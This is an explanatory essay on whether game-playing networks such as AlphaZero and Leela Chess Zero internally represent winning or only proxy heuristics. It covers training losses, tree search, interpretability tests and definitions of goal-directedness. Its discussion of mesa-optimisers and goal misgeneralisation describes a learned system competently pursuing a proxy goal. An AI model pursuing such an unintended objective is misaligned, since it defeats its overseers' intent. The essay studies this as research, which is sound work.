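# Does a Trained Network Represent Its End Goal, or Only Heuristics That Correlate with It?

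## How AlphaZero's network is trained, and the question it raises

AlphaZero is a game-playing program from the company DeepMind. It learned chess, Go and shogi (Japanese chess) by playing against itself, starting with only the rules. After four hours of training on chess, it was stronger than Stockfish, the 2016 computer champion. AlphaZero chooses moves using a neural network and a search program, and DeepMind trained the network towards a single outcome, the result of the game. Winning is therefore the system's end goal, in the sense of what the training was for. This leaves open whether anything inside the trained network represents winning. The network may choose moves using an internal estimate of who will win, or it may have learned many heuristics, which are rules that favour certain moves in certain situations and usually lead to a win. Both kinds of network could play the same moves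 in ordinary positions.

A well-known queen sacrifice shows the difference. Black's king is on h8, behind its own pawns on g7 and h7, with a black rook on f8. White has a knight on h6 and a queen on the open diagonal that leads to g8. White moves the queen to g8, giving check. The knight guards g8, so the king cannot take the queen and the rook must. The rook now fills the only empty square next to the king and no longer guards f7, so the knight moves to f7 and gives checkmate.

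A player who estimates the chance of winning has no reason to avoid losing the queen, because White is certain to win once the rook takes it. A player who counts material and king safety has to weigh one against the other. On the usual scale a queen is worth nine pawns, so this player counts White as nine points down after the capture. The player then adds points for the trapped black king, and whether the total favours the sacrifice depends on how heavily the player weighs a trapped king. You can't tell from the sacrifice alone which player made it, because the counting player may give king safety a large enough weight or may have memorised this pattern.

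Real chess programs have worked much like the counting player. *Mastering Chess and Shogi by Self-Play with a General Reinforcement Learning Algorithm* (Silver, Hubert and colleagues, 2017) describes how the 2016 version of Stockfish evaluated a position *s*. Its programmers chose a list of features φ(*s*), including material, pawn structure, trapped pieces and king safety, and weighted each one partly by hand and partly by automatic tuning. The evaluation was the weighted sum, φ(*s*)ᵀ*w*. Stockfish would still find the queen sacrifice, because its search follows the moves to checkmate. Anyone could read the list of features in its source code.

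Nobody wrote such a list for AlphaZero. In *A general reinforcement learning algorithm that masters chess, shogi, and Go*, Silver, Hubert and colleagues (2018) report that it gave up pieces for long-term advantage in several games against Stockfish. They take this to suggest that its evaluation is more fluid and context-dependent than the older rule-based kind. That seems fair as a contrast with fixed weights, but it leaves open whether the network represents its end goal, since a large enough set of learned heuristics would also be sensitive to context.

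### The network and its two outputs

A neural network is a long calculation with many adjustable numbers, called weights. The input, here a chess position written as numbers, passes through a series of layers. Each layer multiplies the numbers it receives by its weights, adds up the products, applies a simple non-linear step (such as replacing negative sums with zero) and passes the results on. These intermediate results are called activations. After training, the weights stay fixed but the activations differ for every position, so one would look in the activations for whatever the network has computed about a particular position.

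AlphaZero's chess input is a stack of 119 grids, each 8×8. For each of the last eight positions in the game, twelve grids mark where each side's pawns, knights and other pieces stand. The remaining grids record repetitions, castling rights, move counts and the colour to play, and no grid encodes how much a piece is worth.

Most of the layers form a trunk that serves two purposes at once. In AlphaZero the trunk is convolutional, which means that each layer combines the numbers for a square with those for the squares around it. On top of the trunk sit two smaller pieces of network. The policy head gives a probability to every legal move, out of 4,672 moves that the output format can express. The value head produces one number between −1 and +1, a prediction of the game's result. In symbols,

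(**p**, *v*) = *f*_θ(*s*)

where *s* is the position, θ all the weights together, **p** the list of move probabilities and *v* the value.

The value is an expected result, which differs slightly from a win probability. A value of +0.4 fits a position that leads to 70 wins and 30 losses in a hundred games, or one that leads to 40 wins and 60 draws. AlphaGo Zero, the predecessor that played only Go, estimated the probability of winning because its games always ended in a win or a loss. Chess has draws, so Silver and colleagues switched to the expected result.

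### Self-play and the loss

Training starts from random weights, so the program plays the first games badly. Before each move, it runs a Monte Carlo tree search (MCTS), a procedure outside the network that explores sequences of moves, guided by the network's two outputs. During training, each search consists of 800 simulations. The search gives more simulations to moves that look better, and each move's share of the simulations becomes its probability in a second list, **π**. The program draws its move from **π**, plays it, and searches again from the new position. When the game ends, the rules determine the result *z*, which is +1 for a win, 0 for a draw, and −1 for a loss. Games that run past a length limit count as draws.

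Each position from the game now comes with two targets, the search's preferences **π** and the eventual result *z*. The training procedure compares the network's outputs with them by means of a loss, a number that is lower the better the outputs match:

*l* = (*z* − *v*)² − **π**ᵀ log **p** + *c*‖θ‖²

It then shifts every weight slightly in the direction that lowers the loss (gradient descent), and the updated network plays the next games. For chess, Silver and colleagues ran 700,000 updates, each on 4,096 positions taken from 44 million games. The run took about nine hours on thousands of specialised chips.

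The first term, (*z* − *v*)², trains the value head. If the network gave a position +0.2 and the player went on to win, the term is 0.8² = 0.64; after a loss it is 1.2² = 1.44. One game is not enough to tell whether +0.2 was right. Over many games from similar positions, the average squared error equals the variance of the results, which the network cannot change, plus the squared distance between *v* and the average result. This error is smallest when *v* equals the average result, which is why *v* can be read as an expectation.

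The second term, −**π**ᵀ log **p**, trains the policy head. This term, called cross-entropy, multiplies the search's probability for each move by the logarithm of the network's probability for the same move, sums the products and flips the sign. Suppose the search gave three moves 75, 20 and 5 per cent of its simulations, and the network had given them 20, 70 and 10 per cent. The term is then about 1.39. Its minimum, about 0.69, occurs when the network's probabilities equal the search's. In effect, the policy head learns to predict, without searching, the move probabilities that a search of 800 simulations would produce.

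The third term, *c*‖θ‖², is a small constant *c* times the sum of the squared weights. It keeps the weights from growing large, which is a common way to help prevent a network from fitting chance patterns in the training data, and is unrelated to chess.

Only the first term contains the result of the game, *z*, so the result affects the policy head only indirectly. The policy head, which proposes moves, learns to imitate a search that is itself guided by predictions of winning. The search favors moves that lead to positions with high values, and when a simulation reaches the end of a game, it uses the exact result under the rules. The result also affects the policy head through the shared trunk, because both terms adjust the trunk's weights.

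The loss also depends only on the network's outputs, apart from a mild penalty on large weights. Two networks that give the same **p** and *v* on every training position do equally well on its first two terms, however they compute them. Having more material usually goes with winning, so a trunk that computes material and king safety and combines them sensibly will reduce the first term a lot. Material is then a proxy, a feature that accompanies the end goal in training but can fail to do so elsewhere. The formula allows a *v* made mostly of proxies, but it also allows one made of something better.

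The formula has no term for winning quickly, and this can affect play. *Evaluation beyond Task Performance* (Lovering, Forde and colleagues, 2022) reports this effect in an AlphaZero-style agent for Hex, a game in which each player tries to connect two sides of a board. In one position the agent could win immediately, but in most of 100 runs its search put more probability on another move that also won but took longer. From a second won position, 49 of 100 continuations used more moves than necessary. Almost every available move there had a value above 0.98, so the search had little basis for preferring the quick ones. MoHex, an older Hex program, connects its pieces immediately because its programmers hard-coded that rule. We would expect these delays from a system that chooses moves by expected result and has no preference among sure wins. But they are weak evidence about the network, because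 the search chose those moves and it uses *v* by design.

### Leela Chess Zero

Most research into the inner workings of such networks uses Leela Chess Zero, or Leela, an open-source chess engine modeled on AlphaZero and developed by volunteers since 2018. Anyone can download its networks. Jenner, Kapur and colleagues (2024) studied a version labeled T82 in *Evidence of Learned Look-Ahead in a Chess-Playing Neural Network*, and Sandmann, Lapuschkin and Samek (2025) studied the same version in *The Algorithm Is Not the Behavior*.

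T82 is a transformer, the type of network behind today's language models. A language model cuts text into tokens, short pieces of words, and keeps a separate list of activations for each. Leela's transformer treats each of the 64 squares of the board as a token. Every square carries 768 numbers, and these pass through 15 layers. In each layer, 24 attention heads move information between squares, near or far, in amounts that depend on the position. (Jenner and colleagues count 109 million weights in all, Sandmann and colleagues about 95 million.)

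The policy head scores a move using only two of the 64 lists, the one for the square the piece leaves and the one for the square where it lands. The value head shrinks each square's list to 32 numbers, joins all 64 lists together, and computes separate chances of a win, a draw and a loss from the result. Because the two heads process the same final activations separately, a quantity that affects one may not affect the other. A third head predicts how many moves are left, and the search can use this prediction to prefer shorter wins, a preference the Hex agent lacked.

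Leela's developers wanted this design to make the engine play better. *Chessformer* (Monroe, Eilender and colleagues, 2026) reports that it added more than 100 points on the Elo rating scale, where a new release of a major engine rarely gains more than 50. The design appeals to researchers because each list of activations belongs to a particular square, so a change in the list for h4 probably has to do with h4. Activations are harder to link to individual squares in a convolutional network, with its mixed grids.

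Results from Leela should be applied to AlphaZero with some caution. Jenner and colleagues explain that T82's developers trained it on searches run by an earlier Leela network, rather than on games T82 generated itself, though the targets were of a similar kind.

### Looking inside, and why it matters

Researchers use four main tools to study this question. A probe is a small model trained to read a chosen quantity, such as the material balance or the chance of winning, from the network's activations. If it succeeds, the information is present, though the network may not use it. To test whether the network does use it, researchers can apply activation patching, which means running the network on two nearly identical positions, such as one with and one without a particular pawn, copying some activations from one run into the other, and checking whether the move the network selects changes.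 Ablation removes a component, or sets its activations to zero, to measure how much the output depended on it. Steering adds a chosen direction to the activations, such as one associated with king safety, to shift how the network plays.

Knowing whether a network represents its end goal or only heuristics that correlate with it matters first for predicting what it will do. Consider an endgame where White has a bishop and a pawn on the edge of the board against a lone king. White is about four points ahead in material, but if the bishop cannot control the corner square where the pawn would promote, and Black's king reaches that corner, the game is a draw. A player that goes by material will trade pieces to reach this endgame, while one that goes by the expected result will avoid it, provided its estimate is still accurate in such a position. The two players might have identical records up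 to that point. Experimenters have deliberately put other trained systems in situations where the intended goal and a correlated one favour different actions. If a system then competently pursues the wrong goal, it is a case of goal misgeneralisation.

The answer also affects whether researchers could inspect or change a network's goal by working on its internals. If an identifiable set of activations represents the expected result and the network uses it to choose moves, a researcher could check what it tracks in unfamiliar positions before relying on the system there. They might even reverse its sign and get a network that plays to lose with all its former skill. If the moves instead come from thousands of heuristics, each tied to its own kind of position, no single representation of the goal exists to read or edit, and changing what the system pursues would mean changing most of the heuristics.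 Jenner and colleagues suggest Leela as a possible test bed for the risks of learned optimisation, where a network has come to optimise for something internally. Chess is useful for that work because the rules define winning exactly, which gives researchers a definite standard to compare a candidate internal representation against.

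## What would count as representing a goal explicitly

The rules of chess define winning, but researchers have proposed several conflicting definitions of what it would take for a network to represent winning as its goal. Some require a particular structure inside the system, while others depend only on how well a goal predicts what the system does.

*Risks from Learned Optimization in Advanced Machine Learning Systems* (Hubinger, van Merwijk and colleagues, 2019) sets one of the stricter standards. It defines an optimiser as a system that explicitly represents an objective and searches internally through possible outputs, plans or strategies for ones that score well on it. Whether a system is an optimiser therefore depends on the algorithm it runs. A bottle cap keeps water in a bottle very reliably, but it isn't an optimiser because it does no searching, and the optimisation was done by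 the person who designed it.

Training is a search of this kind, since gradient descent looks for weights that give a low loss. Hubinger and colleagues call the training procedure the base optimiser. If the trained network also searches using an objective, they call it a mesa-optimiser ("mesa" is a coined opposite of "meta") and its objective the mesa-objective. Nobody specifies the mesa-objective, so it may differ from the objective in the loss. Suppose an agent earns reward for reaching doors, and every door in its training mazes is red. An agent that seeks doors and one that seeks red things will earn the same reward. Their behaviour would differ in a maze with blue doors and red objects that aren't doors.

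An observer could also infer an objective from behaviour alone, which Hubinger and colleagues call the behavioural objective. Arguably every system has one, but it can be uninformative. For example, a bottle cap's behavioural objective is to behave like a bottle cap.

AlphaZero as a whole meets the definition by design, because its programmers wrote the tree search and made it favour moves with high values. It is an open question whether the network alone meets it when it picks a move without the search. The network might estimate the result of each legal move in a single pass and choose the move with the highest estimate. It would then represent winning and act on it, but it would hardly be searching. Hubinger and colleagues themselves say it is unclear whether search is necessary or sufficient for a system to have a coherent objective.

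*The Alignment Problem from a Deep Learning Perspective* (Ngo, Chan and Mindermann, 2022) uses a looser definition. A policy, the rule a system follows to pick its actions, plans towards internally-represented goals if it consistently picks actions by predicting whether they will lead to outcomes from some favoured set. The paper's example is PlaNet, an agent that learns three models. A state model estimates the current situation from past observations, a transition model predicts the next situation after an action, and a reward model predicts the reward in a given situation. To act, PlaNet generates many possible action sequences, uses the transition model to predict where each would lead, adds up the predicted rewards along the way, and refines its plan accordingly.

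With PlaNet, a researcher can look for the goal in the reward model. If that model has learned to recognise the desired outcomes robustly, those outcomes count as goals under the definition. The reward model and the transition model can also fail separately. Ngo and colleagues point out that when such an agent's reward model is systematically biased, a better transition model can make matters worse, because the agent gets better at reaching the wrong outcome.

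A single network with no separate reward model could still qualify if its weights and activations played the same roles. Ngo and colleagues mention AlphaZero as a system that learned robust representations of outcomes, and cite research that found human chess concepts such as king safety inside it. This example is weaker than it looks because king safety is a proxy for winning, and a network could represent it well without representing the result of the game. Ngo and colleagues also consider a stricter definition, closer to the mesa-optimiser, under which the network must make decisions using an internal value, reward or utility function over high-level outcomes. They set it aside because it is hard to say precisely what would qualify.

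In *"Clean" vs. "messy" goal-directedness*, Joe Carlsmith, a philosopher who writes about AI risk, distinguishes two ways a system might pursue goals. A clean system has a "goal slot" and a separate engine that pursues whatever the slot contains, so changing the slot redirects the engine and leaves its skill intact. In a messy system, goal-directed behaviour comes from a tangle of heuristics and impulses that particular situations set off, and the goals are hard to separate from the beliefs and abilities. Carlsmith treats this as a spectrum and places humans somewhere in the middle. A bond trader with good rules of thumb may outperform one who reasons through every trade, and then do badly in a different market. Carlsmith puts AlphaStar, a program that plays the video game StarCraft, towards the brittle end, although it adapts to some changes in ways that reliably help it win.

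Carlsmith admits that he isn't fully clear about the distinction himself. Any computation, however clean, consists of smaller steps that don't look goal-directed on their own. So finding a heuristic inside a chess network doesn't by itself show that the whole network is messy.

### Definitions that look only at behaviour

*Towards a Mechanistic Understanding of Goal-Directedness*, a post on the AI Alignment Forum, compares behavioural and mechanistic accounts of goals to two senses of honesty: usually telling the truth and valuing the truth. A behavioural account treats two programs alike if they solve the same mazes, even if one uses good heuristics and the other searches the paths systematically.

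The best-known behavioural account is the philosopher Daniel Dennett's intentional stance. To take this stance towards a chess program, you assume that it wants to win, work out what it ought to believe given the position, and predict that it will make a sensible move. This works so well that it would be hard to play against the program any other way. But according to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Mental Representation*, Dennett denies that this success is sufficient reason to believe in the inner states the explanation seems to refer to.

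Dennett's example is a chess program whose rival designer complained, "It thinks it should get its queen out early." The remark was useful because opponents could count on chasing the queen around the board, yet nothing in the program amounted to that thought. *Inexplicit Information* (Cummins, 1986) describes several ways this could happen. The program might evaluate its least valuable pieces first and move the queen only when no other move scores well enough. If its scoring rewards aggression, few moves will score well in the opening, so the queen will come out early. Alternatively, its tactics for controlling the centre might be poor, so that good opponents can force the queen out. The program might even contain the instruction to deploy the queen early. Cummins argues that it would then execute the rule without representing it, much as a rubber band stretches when pulled. All these programs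 support the same prediction about the queen, but they would need different repairs and would behave differently against weaker opponents.

*Measuring Goal-Directedness* (MacDermott, Fox and colleagues, 2024) quantifies Dennett's idea. Its measure, maximum-entropy goal-directedness (MEG), is how much better one can predict a system's decisions by assuming it pursues a given goal than by assuming it acts at random. The goal is expressed as a utility function *U*, which assigns a number to every outcome.

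A weak chess player may still be trying to win, so the measure can't assume perfect play. For each average utility that is achievable, MacDermott and colleagues take the policy that achieves exactly that average and is otherwise as random as possible, meaning that it has maximum entropy. These model policies cover every level of competence. MEG uses the one that predicts the system best:

MEG_*U*(π) = max_π′ E_π [ Σ_*D* ( log π′(*D* | Pa_*D*) − log (1/|dom(*D*)|) ) ]

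Here π is the policy under study (no longer the search's list of move probabilities), and π′ ranges over the model policies. *D* ranges over the system's decisions, Pa_*D* is the information available at *D*, and |dom(*D*)| is the number of options at *D*. E_π is the average over what happens when the system follows π.

A mouse sees cheese to its left or right, with equal chance, and moves towards it with probability 0.8. Let *U* be +1 if the mouse gets the cheese and −1 if it doesn't. For a single decision, each model policy gives an option a probability proportional to exp(β × expected utility), where a larger β means more reliable choices. The model policy that best predicts the mouse also moves towards the cheese 80 per cent of the time, so e^β / (e^β + e^−β) = 0.8, which gives β = ln 2. Its average log probability is 0.8 ln 0.8 + 0.2 ln 0.2, or about −0.50, compared with ln 0.5, or about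 −0.69, for random guessing. The mouse's MEG is the difference, 0.19. A mouse that always goes to the cheese scores 0.69, the maximum for two options, and one that moves at random scores 0. A mouse that always flees the cheese also scores 0.69, because β can be negative, which lets *U* predict its choices just as well.

The formula doesn't include how a system arrives at π, so two networks that play the same moves in the same positions get the same score. MacDermott and colleagues acknowledge that the score also depends on which variables the observer chooses to measure. It depends on the situations in which it is measured too, because a spurious goal that correlates with the true one in those situations may predict behaviour well. They also prove that when a system's decisions affect a target only through some intermediate variables, the system scores at least as high for those variables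 as for the target. MEG therefore can't distinguish what a system pursues for its own sake from a step towards it. They suggest that working out the algorithm inside a network could help with choosing variables and with changes of situation, though they considered that research too immature to rely on.

Behaviour can also make an agent seem to lack a goal that it has. *A Behavioural and Representational Evaluation of Goal-Directedness in Language Model Agents* (2026) points out that an agent may miss its goal while acting sensibly on mistaken beliefs. For example, a chess player who heads for a drawn endgame because they wrongly think it is winning is still trying to win.

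### Three questions inside the one

The question of whether a network represents its end goal or only heuristics combines three separate questions: which quantity the network represents, how it computes that quantity, and whether its moves depend on it.

Whether a system has an explicit objective is a separate question from what quantity that objective measures. The 2016 version of Stockfish, for example, searched for moves using an explicit number, but that number was a proxy for winning, computed as a weighted sum of features such as material.

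The scale of the number doesn't matter. Abel and Ho (2026), in *The syntax and semantics of goals*, compare goals with sentences, where different wordings can share a meaning. Two utility functions mean the same thing if they express the same preferences, and a standard result in decision theory guarantees this when one is a positive multiple of the other plus a constant. If *v* is the expected result of a chess game, researchers who find 3*v* + 2 in a network's activations have found the expected result. Win probability is a different quantity, because chess has draws. Between two positions with the same expected result, a player who goes by expected result has no preference, but a player who cares only about the chance of winning prefers the one less likely to end in a draw.

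No practical chess program can calculate every line to the end, so any estimate of the result must rely on shortcuts. A network may estimate its chance of winning by combining heuristics about pawns, open files and exposed kings. This still counts as an estimate of winning to the extent that it follows the actual result when the individual heuristics point to a different one.

A network can also encode a quantity that does not affect its behaviour. For example, AlphaZero's value head could predict the result well while the policy head chose moves from memorised patterns. Abel and Ho treat control over behaviour as a central property of goals, unlike desires, which may not affect what anyone does. Cummins similarly holds that whether information is explicit depends on which representations exist while the system runs and how the system uses them.

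### Three players and a sacrifice

Three imaginary players, with invented numbers, illustrate how these questions differ. The estimating player estimates the expected result of each possible move, on AlphaZero's scale from −1 to +1, and plays the move with the highest estimate. The counting player adds up the material and king safety that each move would leave and plays the move with the highest total. The rule-following player applies a list of rules that each add or subtract votes for certain kinds of move, then plays the move with the most votes.

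In an ordinary position, White can take an undefended knight, castle, or advance a pawn. In the sacrifice position, a black pawn attacks a white rook. White can give up the rook for an attack that nearly always wins, use it to take a pawn, or retreat it.

| Position | Move | Expected result | Points | Votes |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | Take the knight | +0.60 | +3.0 | 5 |
| Ordinary | Castle | +0.15 | +0.5 | 2 |
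| Ordinary | Advance a pawn | +0.10 | +0.2 | 1 |
| Sacrifice | Give up the rook | +0.90 | −2.5 | −1 |
| Sacrifice | Take a pawn | +0.10 | +1.0 | 2 |
| Sacrifice | Retreat the rook | +0.05 | 0.0 | 4 |

All three players take the knight. In that position, each player's MEG score is ln 3 (about 1.10), the maximum for three options, whether the supposed goal is winning or having more points. In the sacrifice position, the estimating player gives up the rook, the counting player takes the pawn, and the rule-following player retreats.

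The counting player rejects the sacrifice because it subtracts 5 points for the rook and adds only 2.5 for Black's exposed king. If it valued the exposed king at 6.5, the total would be +1.5 and it would give up the rook too. One sacrifice can therefore rule out a particular set of weights, but not counting in general. A convincing test needs many positions, chosen so that no single reasonable set of weights gives the right answer in all of them.

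The counting player could also convert its points into something that looks like an expected result. The formula tanh(points/4) maps any total to a number between −1 and +1, and gives the three moves in the sacrifice position −0.55, +0.24 and 0. The player still takes the pawn, because the conversion never changes which total is highest. The converted numbers would still only reflect the point count, so they would be a poor estimate of who wins. If someone kept adding features until the number also matched the results of sacrifices, endgames and blocked positions, it would still be made of heuristics, but it would have become an estimate of who wins. This change happens at no sharp line, and disagreements about a real network may be about where to draw one.

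The rule-following player's votes rank the moves without predicting anything about the game. A rule such as "move an attacked rook to safety" matches a kind of move to a kind of situation, and the player can apply it without estimating what will follow. A network's move probabilities could arise in the same way.

### Four tests

An explicit goal representation, as the term is used from here on, is an identifiable internal variable that stands for the end goal and that the system uses to choose actions. The three questions lead to four tests for one:

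1. Decoding: a researcher can read the outcome, such as the expected result of the game, from the network's activations.
2. Dependence: changing those activations changes the chosen action in the way the decoded quantity predicts.
3. Context: the same variable keeps tracking the outcome and guiding actions in unfamiliar situations, including ones where the usual proxies mislead.
4. Editing: changing only that variable, or the way the system uses it, makes the system competently pursue a different outcome.

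Decoding is the easiest test to pass, but also the easiest to misread. A large enough probe could learn to evaluate positions from the locations of the pieces, so a success may reflect what the probe has learned more than what the network has. To count as evidence, the decoded result should also be more accurate than a prediction from material and other known proxies, since the stronger side usually has more material.

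Requiring the network's behavior to depend on a variable rules out variables that are present but unused. The behavior should also change in the expected direction, because a large intervention can damage the network, and a different move might only result from that damage. It would be better evidence if the network declined a good sacrifice after someone lowered its internal estimate of that sacrifice and left its estimates of the alternatives unchanged.

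The context test separates the estimating player from the counting player, who would pass the decoding and dependence tests if researchers used only ordinary positions. A network that fails the context test by misjudging an unusual endgame may represent a proxy instead of the end goal, or it may represent the right quantity but estimate it badly. Errors that consistently favor the side with more material are evidence for the proxy.

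Psychologists have long used something like the editing test on animals. Abel and Ho describe reward devaluation, in which an outcome stops being rewarding, for instance because the experimenters move the water in a maze. Psychologists take it as evidence of a goal if a rat soon stops going to the old place, and suspect a habit if it keeps going. A chess network's weights are fixed after training, so it can't learn that winning has lost its value, and researchers would have to make the change inside it.

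Suppose someone reverses the sign of each player's numbers. In the sacrifice position, the estimating player now retreats the rook, the move with the lowest expected result, as a player trying to lose should. The counting player now minimizes its points, so it gives up the rook and gets a winning attack. Its failure to lose shows that its variable never stood for the result. The rule-following player, with its votes reversed, also sacrifices the rook, because its rules had ranked that move lowest. To make this player lose skilfully, someone would have to rewrite its rules.

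A network that passes the other tests but fails the editing test could still represent winning, because the representation may be tangled up with the rest of the network, as in Carlsmith's messy case. Such a network would be hard to redirect. None of the tests requires an internal search, so they can identify an explicit goal in a system that is not a mesa-optimiser.

### Can anyone measure this objectively?

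In *Goal-Directedness is in the Eye of the Beholder*, Rajcic and Søgaard (2025) argue that goal-directedness has no objective measure. They say that attempts to measure it only show how well a formal model fits a system, and that several models may fit equally well. They apply this argument to behavioural measures, mainly MEG, and to attempts to find goals in a network's internals.

Their most important objection concerns how finely to describe a goal. A mouse that heads for cheese may want that piece of cheese, any cheese, or just relief from hunger, and it may want to eat the cheese now or keep it for later. If one description of a goal lists conditions *p*₁ to *p*ₙ, another can add a condition *p*ₙ₊₁, and it is hard to say which goal the system pursues. They also give the example of winning a tennis match versus winning it by a certain margin.

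MacDermott and colleagues had already found a case of this. They computed optimal policies for an agent that earned reward anywhere in a group of squares on a grid, and gradually enlarged the group. The score for the actual reward fell, because the group became easier to reach and success was weaker evidence of a goal. When they instead searched for the goal that best explained the agent's behaviour, the score stayed high. The agent always went to the nearest rewarded squares, so a goal that included only those squares explained its behaviour better than the reward it was optimising.

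This is a serious problem for anyone trying to discover an unknown system's goal from scratch, since there are endlessly many possible descriptions. It is less serious when testing one named candidate. Researchers who ask whether a chess network represents the expected result can compare that hypothesis with specific rivals, such as material or winning quickly, in positions where the predictions differ. For example, the Hex agent that Lovering and colleagues studied often delayed its wins, which counts against the hypothesis that its goal was to win quickly. Such comparisons can show that the expected result explains a network better than each rival tried so far, but they can't exclude every finer description.

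The candidate goal does need a precise statement. Rajcic and Søgaard object that models like MEG's assume a single agent, and that calculations for agents who respond to one another quickly become intractable. In chess, the chance of winning depends on the opponent. AlphaZero's value has a definite meaning because its opponent in training is always a copy of itself. A sacrifice that fails against that copy might work against a beginner, so a researcher probing for "winning" has to specify the opponent.

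Some of their other cases provide no evidence about a system's goal because the system can't affect the utility. If there is no cheese in the maze, wandering at random is as good as any other strategy. If a black hole will pull the mouse in whichever way it moves, every path "reaches" the black hole. MEG gives such cases a score of zero, as MacDermott and colleagues intend, since they hold that a system can't be directed towards a goal it has no influence over. The chess equivalent is a position where every move wins or every move loses, which researchers can avoid using.

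Rajcic and Søgaard object to looking for goals inside a network because different mechanisms can produce the same goal-directed behaviour, which is known as multiple realisability. They trained up to 1,000 small networks on one of two classification tasks, then trained a probe to identify a network's task from its raw weights. The probe did no better than chance. They conclude that networks don't encode goals directly, though they allow that the choice of probe may explain the failure. The experiment has little bearing on chess networks, because its "goals" were ways of sorting data points, with no outcome to bring about, and its probe had to work on hundreds of separately trained networks. A researcher who studies Leela reads activations from a single network, position by position, and can change them to see what depends on them. Multiple realisability still limits what can be concluded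 from a failed search, because the network may represent the game's result in a form the probe couldn't read, or in several places at once.

They also cite research on mice that found brain activity tracking progress through a task, which could guide the animals without a separate representation of the goal. A chess network might likewise have a variable for how far the game has advanced towards its end, which is another rival explanation to test.

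Rajcic and Søgaard accept that measures of goal-directedness may be useful in practice if researchers state their assumptions, but they still object that a goal may lie partly outside the system. They imagine a mouse that searches for cheese but is aware only of searching for something yellow. An observer may reasonably describe the mouse as seeking cheese. The tests above would find a variable for yellow, which is a proxy for cheese, and that finding is more useful for predicting what the mouse will do when it meets a yellow sponge.

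## Where the objective sits in AlphaZero's search, value output and move output

Applying these tests to AlphaZero requires choosing which part to test, because winning plays a different role in each. The rules score finished games, the value head estimates that score for unfinished ones, and the policy head is trained to match the search's move choices. Programmers wrote the rules and the search, so their code shows how winning affects them. The two heads are trained, and their code specifies little more than the size of their layers.

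### How the search chooses a move

The search builds a tree of positions, starting from the current one. For each move *a* in a position *s*, it stores *N*(*s*, *a*), the number of simulations that have tried the move, and *Q*(*s*, *a*), the average value those simulations found. Each simulation starts at the current position and keeps taking the move with the highest total of *Q* and an exploration term *U*. Neumann and Gros (2024), in *AlphaZero Neural Scaling and Zipf's Law*, give the exploration term as

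*U*(*s*, *a*) = *c* · *p*(*s*, *a*) · √(Σ_*b* *N*(*s*, *b*)) / (1 + *N*(*s*, *a*))

Here *p*(*s*, *a*) is the policy head's probability for the move, the sum counts the simulations that have gone on from *s*, and the constant *c* sets how much the search explores. When a simulation reaches a position that isn't in the tree yet, the search adds it and takes a value from the value head, or from the rules if the game is over. It then updates the average for each move on the path to that position, flipping the sign between turns because a good result for White is a bad one for Black.

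The search first tries moves to which the policy head gives a high probability. Each try increases the denominator of that move's *U*, so its *U* tends to shrink, while the *U* of a move that isn't being tried slowly grows. The search therefore eventually tries every move with a nonzero probability. In matches, AlphaZero plays the move with the most simulations.

The queen sacrifice on g8 shows how this can overturn the policy head's first choice. Suppose White has only two moves (the numbers here are invented). The policy head gives 80 per cent to a quiet move that keeps the queen and 20 per cent to the sacrifice. The value head gives +0.2 to every position that follows the quiet move. It gives −0.4 both to the position after the sacrifice and to the one after the rook takes the queen, because it overweights the missing queen. White's next move, knight to f7, is checkmate, which the rules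 score as +1. Let *c* be 2.

Both totals start at zero, so this example assumes the first simulation goes to the quiet move, which the policy head prefers. The next four also go to the quiet move. Its total is then 0.2 + 2 × 0.8 × √5 / 6, or about 0.80, and the sacrifice's is 0 + 2 × 0.2 × √5 / 1, or about 0.89. The sixth simulation therefore goes to the sacrifice and returns a value of −0.4. That lowers the sacrifice's total to 0.09, and the search goes back to the quiet move.

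Simulation 24 tries the sacrifice a second time, goes one move further to the rook taking the queen, and returns −0.4 again. Simulation 43 tries it a third time and reaches the checkmate, which returns +1. The sacrifice's average is now (−0.4 − 0.4 + 1) / 3, or about +0.07, still below the quiet move's +0.2. But because the sacrifice has been tried only three times, its exploration term is large, and its total is 0.72 against the quiet move's 0.46. If every later simulation of the sacrifice follows the same line to mate, the sacrifice's average keeps rising.

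| Simulations so far | Quiet move | Sacrifice | Sacrifice's average value |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 5 | 0 | none yet |
| 42 | 40 | 2 | −0.40 |
| 100 | 40 | 60 | +0.95 |
| 800 | 55 | 745 | +1.00 |

A search of 800 simulations gives the sacrifice a probability of 93 per cent, and training moves the policy head's output from 20 per cent towards that figure. Training also corrects the value head, because White goes on to win from positions that the head had scored at −0.4. If the search had stopped after 42 simulations, White would have kept the queen, and neither head would have learned anything about the mate from this position.

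Silver and colleagues explain that AlphaZero averages the network's evaluations over the positions below a move, so errors tend to cancel, whereas the older kind of chess search can carry the single largest error up to the root. Averaging helps less when the value head relies on a proxy. A value head that undervalues every position with a missing queen makes the same error throughout the subtree, so the error remains in the average. In the example, the search recovered only because one line was short enough to end in checkmate.

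### What each head contributes

Neumann and Gros argue that the value head matters much more than the policy head to the moves AlphaZero plays. As the number of simulations grows, *U* vanishes and *Q* determines which moves the search favors. *Q* comes from the value head, while the policy head supplies fixed starting probabilities that mainly affect the early simulations. In actor-critic methods, a common family of training algorithms, a value network helps to train the policy but has no effect on play after training, so replacing it with a random function would not change the agent's moves. The same replacement would make AlphaZero play almost at random, they say, whereas replacing the policy head with equal probabilities for all moves would only make its play somewhat worse.

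They offer this as an intuitive explanation and report no measurements of either replacement. The first half is convincing for most positions, since a search that never reaches the end of a game relies entirely on the value head to estimate who is ahead. It is less convincing near the end of a game. In the queen sacrifice, a search with a random value head would still find the mate, because the score of +1 comes from the rules.

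How much the policy head matters depends on the number of moves and simulations. In the example, it slowed the search, which would have reached the mate at simulation 10 instead of 43 with equal probabilities for the two moves. But a typical chess position has about 30 legal moves. Equal probabilities would spread a few hundred simulations thinly over all of them and their replies, which could make the program play much worse.

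The nearest measurement comes from Ruoss, Delétang and colleagues (2024), in *Amortized Planning with Large-Scale Transformers*. For both AlphaZero and Leela's T82 network, they removed the search and let the value head and the move head each choose moves on its own. They tested the players in a tournament with 400 games between each pair, and on 10,000 chess puzzles, counting a puzzle as solved only if the whole sequence of moves was right.

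| Program | What chooses the move | Tournament Elo | Puzzles solved |
|---|---|---|---|
| AlphaZero | Policy head | 1777 | 56.1% |
| AlphaZero | Value head | 1992 | 82.0% |
| AlphaZero | Search, 400 simulations | 2470 | 95.6% |
| Leela | Policy head | 2292 | 88.6% |
| Leela | Value head | 2418 | 95.9% |
| Leela | Search, 400 simulations | 2858 | 99.6% |

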